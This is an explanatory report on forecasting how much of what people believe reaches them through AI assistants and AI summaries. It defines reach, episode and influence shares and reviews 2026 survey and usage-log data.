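# Forecasting how much of what people believe will reach them through AI

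## How AI came to stand between people and their sources

An information intermediary stands between a person and the original source of a claim, and selects or rewrites what the person sees. For much of the twentieth century, newspapers and broadcasters did most of this work. Search engines and social media feeds took over a large part of it after 2000. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes its own answers to questions, and such systems have since become intermediaries too. People ask them about symptoms and tax rules, and many also read AI-written answers that appear unrequested above their search results.

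Surveys and the history of earlier media offer some basis for forecasting how much of what people believe will reach them through AI. The forecast matters to the companies that build AI systems because it affects how much effort they should put into making the systems truthful and how far they should let the systems go in changing people's minds.

### One question through four channels

Suppose a regulator has just approved a new vaccine and a parent wants to know whether it is safe. The original sources are the clinical trial report and the regulator's review of the trial data. In the trial, researchers gave some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then counted the illnesses and side effects in each group. The report and the review together may run to hundreds of pages, and very few parents will read them.

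A parent who relies on a newspaper has to wait until an editor decides the vaccine deserves space. A reporter then chooses which experts to call and which of the trial's numbers to print. The reporter may have read the trial report or only the press release, and the parent sees neither. But the parent knows who wrote the article, and thousands of other people read the same article, some of them doctors who know the trial well. If it gives the wrong rate of side effects, one of them can write in and the paper can print a correction.

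With a search engine, the parent types a few words and gets a list of pages, which software has selected and ranked partly by how many other sites link to them. The pages may come from a health agency, a hospital, a newspaper, and perhaps a group that campaigns against vaccination. The parent then chooses which to read, which takes some effort and some skill in judging who is behind a page. The trial report may well be on the list, and the parent can open it.

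On a social media feed, the parent may never have asked the question. The parent opens the app to look at friends' photographs and finds a post about the vaccine, because ranking software predicted that this user would stop at it or reply. The post, written by a friend or a stranger, is often a comment on a headline, which condenses an article about the trial. The parent is then several steps from the original source, but can still see who posted, and the replies usually include some disagreement.

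An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that a person chooses to open and ask. The parent writes a full sentence and perhaps adds that the child has asthma. The assistant draws on what it learned from its training text, and often on a live web search, to write a few paragraphs about the vaccine and asthma. It both selects the information and writes the text, tasks that the other channels split among several people and programs. The answer may include links that let the parent check it against the trial report. If the parent doesn't follow them, an error can easily go uncorrected, because no editor saw the answer beforehand and probably no other reader will ever see it. Unlike a newspaper article, the assistant can immediately answer follow-up questions, such as what "rare" means in numbers or what a placebo is. It may also have processed the whole trial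 report when the reporter had time only for the press release.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems may combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface, leaving people fewer occasions to work out how far to trust what they read. They worry in particular about source monitoring, the psychologists' term for how people remember and judge where information came from. A parent who recalls that an alarming claim came from a campaign group can discount it. That is harder if an assistant has presented the group's claim and the health agency's finding in the same even prose. *Position* does not test this argument. It also grants that people have long handed memory and calculation over to writing and machines, and that this has often rearranged mental work rather than caused a decline.

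### Why most beliefs are second-hand

The parent's situation is normal. People take their own date of birth, the distance to the sun and the result of the last election on somebody else's word. The doctor who gives the injection relies on a trial that other people ran, and the statistician who analysed the trial relied on other people to examine the volunteers. Nobody has time to check for themselves more than a small part of what they believe, so everyone has to rely on others, though they have some choice about whom.

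The sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld gave the classic account of how this reliance works in *Personal Influence* (1955). The idea came from an earlier study in which Lazarsfeld and other colleagues followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. They had expected radio and newspapers to change votes directly, but when asked what they had come across in the campaign, people mentioned conversations more often than broadcasts or print. For *Personal Influence*, Katz and Lazarsfeld used interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, and tried to trace whose advice had counted in household shopping, fashion, films and public affairs.

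In a "two-step flow", the media first reach opinion leaders, people who follow a subject more closely than those around them. The opinion leaders then pass on what they have read or heard, with their own interpretation, to family, friends and neighbours. There were opinion leaders at every level of society, and the woman others consulted about fashion was often not the one they consulted about politics.

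Later work narrowed the claim. Paul Deutschmann and Wayne Danielson found in 1960 that most people learned of major news events directly from the media, and that conversation mainly added to what they already knew. So the second step, conversation, probably matters less for learning a fact, such as a vaccine's approval, than for making a judgement, such as whether to give the vaccine to one's own child.

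An AI assistant doesn't fit neatly into either step because it has features of both. It works from published coverage, as a newspaper reader does, and answers a person's particular worry in conversation, as a well-informed neighbour would. But a neighbour in Decatur who misunderstood something could mislead only a small circle, since people on the next street had a different neighbour, while one widely used assistant can give the same mistaken answer in a very large number of separate conversations.

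Opinion leaders also get information from AI assistants. A nurse may ask an assistant about a vaccine, then use the answer to reassure a sister. The sister now holds a belief that came through an AI system, though she has never used one. A count of AI users does not include her, which is one reason the number of people who use AI does not measure the share of beliefs that pass through it.

### Assistants, summaries and the number of users

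People also encounter AI-written information without going to an assistant, through AI summaries, which are AI-written answers shown inside another service, most often above search results. The parent who types the vaccine question into Google may find one above the links, without having chosen to consult an AI system, and may not realize that one wrote it. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) similarly distinguishes AI systems that people use intentionally from those they encounter incidentally. It reports a nine-country survey by Simon, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Richard Fletcher, in which each route already reached roughly half of respondents or more in a given week. News sites now also show AI summaries, usually as a few bullet points at the top of an article.

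A forecaster has to separate the use of AI assistants from exposure to AI summaries because they grow for different reasons. Assistant use rises as individuals form a habit of asking. Exposure to summaries depends mostly on what a few large companies put on their pages, so it can jump within weeks of a design change, and could fall just as fast if a company or a regulator reversed the change. Readers can also question an assistant about a doubtful point, while a summary appears directly above other sources that they may or may not scroll down to read.

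The best-known measure of scale is ChatGPT's user total. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, repeated the number that autumn in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. According to Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, Fry added that ChatGPT now receives roughly one search-like query for every five that Google receives. The user total has grown quickly. An AFP report, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), put it at 900 million a week in late February and at over one billion, across all of OpenAI's products, at the end of July.

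The figure of 1.2 billion equals about one in seven of the world's people, but it is too high as a count of distinct people using ChatGPT. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI's own researchers acknowledged that their method counts someone with two accounts twice and can count a logged-out visitor again on each new device. Nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of the overlap. A count of people using any AI assistant would also have to add those who use only Gemini, Claude or another rival. The comparison with Google is less reliable. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison. The result also depends heavily on what counts as "search-like". Both figures support the modest conclusion that asking an AI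 assistant is already an ordinary way to look something up, and that Google still handles several times as many searches.

### Alignment, honesty and persuasion

Alignment is the work of making an AI system act on goals and values that the people who build it and live with it would endorse. Gutoreva and colleagues want a broader definition. They believe that nobody can make AI safe by constraining it from outside, and that alignment requires designing the person and the system together as one thinking unit. The narrower definition is more useful for a forecast because it focuses on what a developer can change, which is how it trains, tests and presents its model. It is still compatible with their observation that the user's habits matter.

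An honest system asserts only what it has good reason to believe, with no more confidence than the evidence supports, and does not mislead by leaving things out. If an assistant told the worried parent about six real cases of bad reactions but not that the trial had thirty thousand volunteers, its answer would be dishonest even though every sentence was accurate.

Persuasion is communication meant to change what someone believes or does. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing. Showing a doubtful parent the trial data to change their mind is persuasion, and so is frightening them, but only the first lets the parent see what is going on and weigh it. Persuasion is also distinct from dishonesty, since a system can persuade someone using only true statements and can mislead someone without promoting any view.

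A forecast of how much people will rely on AI matters because developers have to weigh honesty and restraint against other goals, such as speed, low cost and an agreeable manner. If assistants remain a minor source, people who get a slanted answer about vaccines will also hear from newspapers, doctors and neighbours. Fewer independent voices will remain to expose the slant if assistants become the main source on many subjects. It seems right that a system should be honest whatever the size of its audience, but how many staff and tests a company should devote to honesty, and how much usefulness it should give up to limit persuasion, depend on the stakes.

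Developers also have to make corrections early. In Simon's survey, 64% of respondents chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while 21% said they got more reliable information from it than from other sources. Yet among those who had used it to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. People seem to use AI for convenience and trust what it tells them, so a developer cannot count on users to leave when accuracy slips. Those who use AI for information also report using news less and search engines less still, so they are giving up some of the places where they might have noticed a mistake. Users who are accustomed to an assistant that agrees with them may well resent a later version that does not, and the company would risk losing customers by making the change. Earlier media took years to become part of people's daily routines, so there is probably still some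 time.

The forecaster first decides what to count, because a share of users, a share of occasions on which people take in information and a share of actual changes of mind can give very different answers. The forecaster then estimates the present level from surveys and usage data, and uses the history of television, search and social media to judge how fast and how far such shifts tend to go. Because young people use AI more than older people, the forecaster has to separate change that comes only as one generation replaces another from change happening at every age. The forecaster can then fit a growth curve and give a range for 2030. The last steps are to estimate how often exposure to AI-written information changes a belief, and to consider what the result implies for how much weight developers should give to honesty and to limits on persuasion.

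## Deciding what to count

The "share of belief formation" that passes through AI has no meaning until the forecaster chooses a numerator and a denominator. Simon reports four figures from one survey that could each be taken as the share of people who rely on AI. In the week before they answered, 51% of respondents had used an AI assistant, 57% had seen an AI-written answer among their search results, 38% had used generative AI to get information, and 9% had used it for news. All four figures count people and don't measure how much of what those people read came from AI, or how much of it they believed.

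Denominators are also easy to mix up. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of respondents in 27 markets always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% from a search engine. But only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, so the 4% amounts to roughly four in ten chatbot news users. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4% in its key points beside the 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news. A reader who stops there will think that users trust chatbots and almost never check them, though the article gives the right denominator further down.

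### Three measures

Reach is the share of people who use a channel for a given purpose in a given period, usually a week. A survey can estimate it with one yes-or-no question, which is probably why so many published figures measure reach. It is a good guide to how many people a mistake could affect, but it counts someone who asked an assistant one question that week the same as someone who asks it about everything. Across the Reuters Institute's markets, 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, but only 1% call them their main source.

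An information episode is one occasion on which a person takes in information that could form or change a belief. The episode share is the fraction of these episodes, on one subject, in which an AI system wrote what the person read or heard. Counting episodes works better than counting minutes, because an assistant's answer that takes a minute to read may settle a question that half an hour of television leaves open. The episode share measures how much people depend on AI compared with everything else they read and hear, but it doesn't measure whether they believe what they take in.

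The influence share is how much of the actual change in people's beliefs about a subject is caused by AI systems. It comes closest to what a developer needs to know but is by far the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what people would have believed without seeing the AI-written information. Nobody can observe that directly, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

The three measures can differ widely, as research on "fake news" shows. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, by Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, combined survey answers with the web-browsing records of about 2,500 Americans during the last weeks of the campaign. The researchers estimated that 44.3% of adults visited an article on an untrustworthy site, but that such articles made up only 5.9% of those Americans read on sites covering politics and other hard news. Neither figure shows whether the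 articles changed any votes, and the study's estimates of that effect were so imprecise that the researchers could rule out only very large ones.

Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, used wider denominators and got much lower shares. They counted minutes instead of articles, over three years, and included television. Fake news made up about 1% of the time Americans spent on news and 0.15% of the time they spent on all media, since about 86% of their seven and a half hours of daily media use had nothing to do with news. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review that lists both studies, notes that the browsing records behind the 5.9% left out mobile phones and the Facebook news feed. The gap between 5.9% and 0.15% comes largely from the choice of denominator, which could easily change a forecast about AI by as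 much.

### The formula and an invented town

A forecaster can build the episode share from quantities that are easier to estimate. For a subject *d*, such as health:

**E(d) = Σ s(g) × r(g,d) × f(g,d)**

The sum runs over population groups, such as age groups. For each group *g*, *s* is its share of the population, *r* is AI's reach in the group for that subject, and *f* is the fraction of its users' episodes that go through AI.

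Imagine a town of 1,000 adults, each of whom has ten information episodes about health in a week, or 10,000 in all.

| Age group | People | Reach | Users | Fraction of users' episodes through AI | AI episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 300 | 60% | 180 | 30% | 540 |
| 35 to 59 | 400 | 40% | 160 | 25% | 400 |
| 60 and over | 300 | 20% | 60 | 10% | 60 |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 25% | 1,000 |

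The formula gives (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25) + (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.10. A reach of 40% therefore corresponds to an episode share of 10%, because people who use AI still get three quarters of their health information elsewhere.

Splitting the town into groups also reveals extremes that an average would hide. In the study by Guess and colleagues, the average was 5.9%, but untrustworthy conservative sites supplied 20.9% of the news read by the tenth of Americans with the most conservative reading habits.

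The formula assumes that everyone has the same number of episodes. Where that is badly wrong, *s* should be the group's share of episodes instead of its share of people. If the under-35s in the town had only five health episodes a week each, the episode share would fall to 8.6%. For news, the correction may raise the share, since the Reuters Institute found that 18% of the heaviest news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day.

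Suppose 1,000 of the town's 10,000 episodes changed what somebody believed, and 120 of those were AI episodes. In 90 of the 120, the person would otherwise have read the same advice on the health agency's website. AI therefore made the difference in only 30 of the 1,000 changes, and the influence share is 3%. If the agency had no such page and everything else stayed the same, AI would have made the difference in all 120, and the influence share would be 12%, higher than the episode share. AI's influence can therefore grow because other sources close, even if people use AI no more than before.

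An episode share does allow a rough check on large claims about influence. Allen and colleagues point out that the prevalence of a kind of content can't show how much influence it has, but can show how potent it would have to be to dominate. At 1% of news consumption, fake news would have to change minds 99 times as effectively, minute for minute, as other news to account for half of all the change. In the town, AI episodes would need to be only nine times as effective as the rest. That still seems hard to achieve, but the multiple falls quickly as the episode share rises, reaching one at 50%.

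The total across subjects is an average of the episode shares, weighted by how important people say each subject is to them. Suppose the town's episode share is 10% for health, 4% for local politics and 30% for cooking, and that residents give health five of ten importance points, politics four and cooking one. The total is 9.6%. A plain average would be 14.7%, mostly because it gives cooking more weight. Stated importance is an imperfect weight, since people may claim to care about politics more than they do. A developer worried about harm might reasonably give health more weight than residents do, and should then publish both totals.

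### Belief offloading

People form no lasting belief from much of what they read. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) try to define when an AI system's answer has become part of what a person believes. They start from cognitive offloading, in which people use their surroundings to reduce mental effort, for example by saving passwords on a computer. Belief offloading is the special case in which a person uses an outside resource, deliberately or not, to form, maintain, retrieve or revise a belief. It matters more than saving a password because a belief guides what the person does and what else they conclude.

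The definition has three conditions. The person holds the belief at least partly because of how the system framed, combined or recommended it (dependence). They then reason from the belief or act on it (commitment). Their thinking and behaviour stay in line with the system's answer over time and in other settings (sustained conformity).

Their main example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks an assistant which grocery store to go to. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain, and the newcomer starts shopping there regularly. Other people come to see the newcomer as rather posh, and eventually the newcomer does too. Without the suggestion, the newcomer might have picked the discount chain ALDI. A different newcomer asks for good prices and good quality, learns that Waitrose is nearer but ALDI is cheaper, and chooses ALDI. Guingrich and colleagues count this as cognitive offloading only, because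 the newcomer delegated the search but still made the decision. The example is slightly awkward because shopping at Waitrose is a habit before it is a belief, but it shows how a small suggestion can keep affecting someone after the conversation ends.

They also separate basic from non-basic cases. In a basic case, the person takes the belief straight from the system, as the Waitrose shopper did. In a non-basic case, the person takes one belief from the system and builds others on it. Someone who accepts an assistant's view of which news sources are reliable may go on to believe many things in articles they would not have trusted without the assistant.

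Belief offloading only partly overlaps with the influence share. Dependence requires only that the system's answer was a real cause of the belief, so the 90 townspeople who would have found the same advice on the agency's website might still qualify. Sustained conformity is stricter than the town's arithmetic, which included changes of mind that lasted only a few days. Guingrich and colleagues are not quite consistent about this condition, since they present all three as necessary but then allow that a case may qualify before the belief has lasted. A forecaster interested in votes or vaccinations should probably require persistence, which means asking people again some weeks later.

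### Hard cases

If a friend repeats a chatbot's answer over dinner, the listener, like the sister whom the nurse reassured about a vaccine, does not count toward reach. The conversation adds nothing to the episode share either, because the friend chose the words. (It would add to the episode share if the friend read the answer aloud from a phone, because an AI system would have written what the listener heard.) But the conversation does add to the influence share if it changes the listener's mind and the friend would not otherwise have said the same thing. In the town, if 20 of the 880 changes of mind that did not come from AI episodes happened this way, the influence share would rise from 3% to 5% and the other two measures would not change. Guingrich and colleagues suspect that this route matters a lot. They cite research on social contagion to argue that beliefs could spread through a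 network even if most of its members never offload any, though they don't test this for beliefs that come from AI.

When a journalist drafts an article with AI, however, the system wrote what the reader reads, so the episode counts even if the reader has never opened an assistant. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of published US news articles. That is a share of articles published, and an article that nobody opens adds no episodes. For articles written partly by AI, a sensible rule is to count the episode if AI wrote the passage from which the reader takes the claim, and to leave it out if AI only corrected the spelling. A journalist who uses AI for research and then writes the article unaided is in the same position as the friend at dinner.

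Surveys will miss many of these episodes because readers often cannot tell whether AI wrote an article. In Simon's survey, 24% recalled seeing a label in the past week that said AI had helped make some content, which is at best a rough guide to how many had read such content. The forecaster can instead treat AI-written articles as a separate channel, estimate its share of episodes from samples of published text and readership data, and add that share to the one for assistants and AI summaries. Episode shares can be added as long as each episode is counted only once, but adding up reach would count people who use several channels more than once.

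When a user who already believes that antibiotics don't cure colds asks an assistant to make sure, the exchange is an information episode and counts toward the episode share. If the user's view stays the same, the exchange adds nothing to the influence share. This rule is simple, but it misses users who were about to give up a belief and kept it because the assistant agreed. The assistant influenced these users too, which is why Guingrich and colleagues include maintaining a belief in their definition. The influence share therefore understates how much AI helps maintain existing beliefs. A survey can capture some of this influence by asking people how confident they are before and after the exchange, as well as what they believe.

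An AI's assessment of a source can matter more than its check of a single fact. According to the Reuters Institute, about a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is. If the answer leads a user to switch newspapers, every article they then read in the new one counts as an ordinary newspaper episode. AI could have a large influence on what that user believes, but the episode share would barely reflect it.

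A request for a recipe counts as an information episode because a recipe contains claims, such as how long to cook chicken. It belongs under cooking, where its low importance keeps it from inflating the total. If the assistant adds that a certain oil causes heart disease, the exchange also counts as an episode about health. A request to shorten an email is not an information episode because it gives the user nothing to believe.

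### Writing a question that has an answer

A forecast is only useful if people can later agree on whether it was right. The question "Will most people get their beliefs from AI by 2030?" doesn't specify which people or which beliefs. "Get" could refer to any of the three measures, and "by 2030" could mean the start of the year or the end. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same future could answer 5% and 95% because they interpret the question differently.

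Forecasters have made this kind of mistake with much simpler subjects. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean a press release, a permit to test driverless taxis or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling regularly, and the dispute went to an arbiter.

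To prevent such disputes, the forecasting platform Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define every term, state the period, name a source that will still exist when the question closes, and decide in advance what happens in borderline cases or if the source disappears. Someone who could see the future should also be able to give a definite answer, a standard called the Clairvoyance Test that the guidelines credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, so Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual ranking of economies before 2050.

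Here is a question about AI that should pass:

> In the Reuters Institute's survey on generative AI and news with fieldwork in 2030, what percentage of respondents, averaged across Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, will say they used generative AI for getting information in the last week? The answer is the figure published by March 31, 2031. If the institute publishes only separate country figures, the answer is their unweighted average. If it runs no such survey, or stops asking about "getting information", the question is void.

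The question has to list the countries because the survey's coverage has already changed. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered those six, with about 2,000 respondents in each, and its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway. An average over nine countries would not be comparable with the earlier six-country average. The question also refers to "respondents" instead of "adults" because the survey recruits people online and so under-represents those who are not online. The Reuters Institute treats differences of two percentage points or less as too small to interpret, so the difference between a result of 59% and one of 60% would mean little.

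The clause about a missing survey is useful because missing data is a common reason for questions to fail. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. They also used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and hired an expert forecaster to check 100 of them. The expert judged that three had no valid answer because the data was unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources allowed by the other two had never published the figure.

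The question about 2030 measures only reach. A survey could measure the episode share by asking people to recall the last time they learned something about their health, and then asking who or what wrote the words they read or heard. If the 1,000 people in the invented town answered accurately, about 100 would name an AI system, which gives the 10% episode share without any estimate of reach. Some would answer wrongly, especially if they had read an AI summary without noticing who wrote it. No survey wording will measure the influence share in the same way, because people seldom know what they would have believed otherwise.

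## Measuring how much people rely on AI today

Most of the public evidence on how much people use AI to get information comes from two organisations. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, surveys people in dozens of countries. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan organisation in Washington, surveys Americans. The two organisations' headline figures for 2026 range from 1% to 77%, mostly because they asked different questions. Technology companies have also published a little about their records of what people type.

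### The main surveys

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* uses a YouGov online survey of about 2,000 people in each of nine countries, conducted between August 14 and September 28, 2026. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, region, education and political leaning so that each sample resembled the country's population in those respects. In the six countries also surveyed in 2024 and 2025, the share of respondents who used standalone AI systems such as ChatGPT weekly rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 51% in 2026.

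Across the same six countries, an average of 38% of people used AI to get information in the past week, and 9% used it for news. Simon reports that 57% saw AI-written answers in their search results, but describes this only as an average "across countries", which could mean six or nine. The equivalent figure for 2025 was 54% in six countries. The three-point rise is poor evidence of growth because the set of countries may have changed.

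More people use AI, and they use it more often. Daily use rose from 7% in 2024 to 16% and then 28%, and the fraction of weekly users who use AI every day rose from about four in ten to more than half. The fraction of weekly users who use it to get information also rose, from about 60% to 75%. The number of AI episodes has therefore probably grown faster than reach. News is different. Only about one weekly user in six used AI for news in each of the three years, so AI news use has grown because more people use AI.

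The midpoint of the fieldwork was in late June in 2025 and in early September in 2026, just over 14 months later. Anyone fitting a curve to these figures should therefore treat the 17-point rise in weekly use as about 14 points a year.

The institute's Digital News Report is a larger yearly survey focused on news. YouGov ran the 2026 edition online from mid-January to the end of February. Weekly use of chatbots for news was 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. The Reuters Institute traces the growth largely to parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and to southern and eastern Europe, where people were already more likely to get news through online platforms. The 10% is not a world average. According to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology*, the samples in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa represent younger English speakers rather than the national population, and only 70% of Indians are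 online.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. They came from Pew's panel, which is drawn from randomly chosen home addresses and includes people who don't use the internet. The survey found that 49% used AI chatbots and 24% did so daily. Searching for information was the most common purpose, at 42%, while 13% used chatbots to get news. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

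Pew also asked non-users, about half of the country, whether they expected to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. Roughly seven in ten thought it unlikely, and lack of interest was the most common major reason for not using one. Only 5% thought it highly likely, and another 16% somewhat likely. If everyone in both groups started and nobody stopped, use would rise from 49% to about 60%. But people are not very good at predicting their own habits, and many current users would probably have said in 2023 that they were unlikely to use a chatbot.

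Pew asked about news and search in more detail in a second survey, in the last week of August. It found that 15% of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year before, and that 1% prefer to get it that way (Haner 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). At least sometimes, 77% come across AI summaries in search results, up from 65% (Eddy 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*).

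Figures for the whole world are much less reliable. Xinhua's *“人工智能+媒体”全球发展年度蓝皮书（2026）* (2026), a Chinese yearbook on AI and the media, cites an estimate by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute that 17.8% of the world's working-age people, or a little under a billion, used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. But OpenAI alone reported 900 million weekly users in late February, and it does not offer ChatGPT in China, where the same yearbook counts more than 700 million users of generative AI. The three figures cannot all measure the same kind of use. OpenAI's total counts some people twice, and the Chinese total may include people who have only used AI features inside other apps. All three figures still indicate that the six countries in the Reuters Institute's series are well ahead of most of the world.

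| What people reported | Level | Earlier level | Who and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a standalone AI system in the past week | 51% | 34% (2025) | Six countries, Aug–Sept 2026 | Reuters Institute |
| Used AI to get information in the past week | 38% | 24% (2025) | Six countries, Aug–Sept 2026 | Simon |
| Used AI for news in the past week | 9% | 6% (2025) | Six countries, Aug–Sept 2026 | Simon |
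| Saw an AI-written answer in search results in the past week | 57% | 54% (2025, six countries) | Six or nine countries, Aug–Sept 2026 | Simon |
| Used an AI chatbot for news in the past week | 10% | 7% (2025) | Digital News Report countries, Jan–Feb 2026 | Reuters Institute |
| Call AI their main source of news | 1% | | Digital News Report countries, Jan–Feb 2026 | Reuters Institute |
| Use AI chatbots | 49% | 33% (2024) | US adults, Feb 2026 | Pew Research Center |
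| Use chatbots to search for information | 42% | | US adults, Feb 2026 | Pew Research Center |
| Read AI summaries in search results | 60% | | US adults, Feb 2026 | Pew Research Center |
| Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% | 9% (2025) | US adults, Aug 2026 | Haner |
| Prefer chatbots for news | 1% | | US adults, Aug 2026 | Haner |
| Come across AI summaries at least sometimes | 77% | 65% (2025) | US adults, Aug 2026 | Eddy |
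| Use generative AI | 17.8% | 15.1% (early 2025) | Working-age people worldwide, early 2026 | Xinhua |

### Why the figures differ

Pew's two surveys could support the claim that 13% of Americans get news from chatbots or that 35% do. In February, respondents went through a list of possible uses of chatbots, and 13% picked news. In August, they were asked how often they got news from chatbots, and 35% answered "often", "sometimes" or "rarely" rather than "never". Six months of growth can't explain much of that gap. Most of it probably comes from the 20% who answered "rarely", most of whom wouldn't have counted themselves as getting news from chatbots without that option. Excluding them, the August figure is 15%, close to February's.

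The period a survey asks about matters just as much. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 61% of respondents had used a standalone AI system at some time, but only 34% had done so in the past week. Either figure could be reported as "AI use", though both come from the same respondents.

Differences between samples are harder to see. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 49% of Americans had used AI in the past week, according to Simon. Only six months earlier, Pew found that 49% used chatbots at all. A weekly figure should be well below one without a time limit. Growth between the surveys can't be the whole explanation, because the figures were also close in 2024, when the institute asked first. Its weekly figure for the US was 31% that year, and Pew's figure for people who had ever used a chatbot was 33%.

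Part of the answer is probably how the two organisations find respondents. YouGov's panel members volunteer to take surveys online. The Reuters Institute acknowledges that such panels leave out people who are offline and include too many who are well educated and socially and politically active. Those are also the people most likely to try a chatbot. Quotas only partly correct for this, because a 70-year-old who joins an online panel is unlikely to be typical of 70-year-olds. The institute also asks about a list of systems (13 in 2025) and counts anyone who has used at least one. A long list helps people remember what they have used, and may lead the survey to count people who used an assistant inside WhatsApp without thinking of it as a chatbot.

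Pew changed its wording between 2024 and 2026, so the 33% and 49% figures are not directly comparable. It first asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. The new question is whether people "ever use" chatbots. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have answered yes to the old question but might well answer no to the new one, so the true rise may be larger than 16 points.

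All these surveys also rely on people noticing and remembering what they read, and AI summaries are easy to miss. In August, 9% of Americans weren't sure how often they came across them. The share who say they see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year. Eddy notes that this may be because search engines show more summaries, because people notice them more, or both.

People can also remember summaries they never saw. In 2025, 29% of the Reuters Institute's French respondents recalled seeing an AI-written answer to a search in the past week, although Google had not yet launched its summaries in France. Some will have used another search engine that did show AI answers, and others may have mistaken an ordinary extract from a web page for one. In the extreme case, if all of that 29% were mistaken and people elsewhere who had seen no summary made the same mistake at the same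 rate, the UK's figure of 64% would fall to 49%. The real correction must be smaller, but it could easily be larger than the year-to-year changes that make headlines.

Weekly use and weekly exposure to summaries are the right figures for estimating how many people a mistake could affect. The six-country series is the best guide to change over time, since it has three comparable surveys. Pew's sample makes it the better guide to the level in the US, though not elsewhere. The right measure of how far people depend on AI for news is the 1% who call it their main source or prefer it, not the 10% or the 15%. The two organisations used different samples and questions, so it is reassuring that both arrived at 1%.

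### What people type

A usage log records what users asked, so it doesn't depend on their memory. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) uses a sample of ChatGPT messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026. OpenAI sorts them into "asking", where the user wants information or clarification; "doing", where the user wants ChatGPT to perform a task or produce something; and "expressing", where the user shares a view or a feeling but wants no information or action.

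*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI study classed 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. In July 2025, about 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If 49% of these were asking, the average user asked for information or clarification about 13 times a week. The number of information episodes must be lower, since people often send several messages about one thing. A minority of heavy users probably also pulls the average up.

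The "asking" category only roughly matches information episodes. It misses some, such as when a parent pastes in a trial report and requests a summary. That counts as "doing", but the parent then reads several paragraphs of AI-written information about a vaccine. The category also includes requests that teach the user almost nothing, such as which of two birthday messages sounds warmer. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is bigger.

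The data are also limited to accounts that individuals manage themselves, which leaves out those that companies provide to their staff. They exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and contain nothing about Gemini (used by 24% of Americans), Copilot (17%) or Meta AI (14%). Above all, OpenAI can't see what its users read outside ChatGPT, so its logs can supply only the numerator of an episode share.

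Researchers outside AI companies have to work with conversations that users have agreed to make public. Zu assembled 4.3 million of them, from 2023 to 2025, to find out how often people talk to AI about politics. Two language models labelled the users' messages. Zu defined politics broadly, as anything concerning public power or government, so it includes questions about how to claim a benefit as well as questions about a candidate.

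Politics came up in 3.9% of the conversations. Of the political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% asked for help with writing, and 11.8% asked for work on a document, such as translating or summarising it. Only 9.4% contained opinion or argument. In the largest of the three datasets, elections and voting accounted for 4.8% of political conversations, while government services and policy each accounted for about 18.7%. The result of the 2024 US presidential election did not substantially change how often Americans raised politics, but their political messages became more opinionated and more hostile.

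Zu also had people label 3,000 of the messages, and their labels matched the model's on 85% of them. The model caught 92% of the messages that people considered political, but people disagreed with 23% of its political labels. The 3.9% figure is therefore probably somewhat high.

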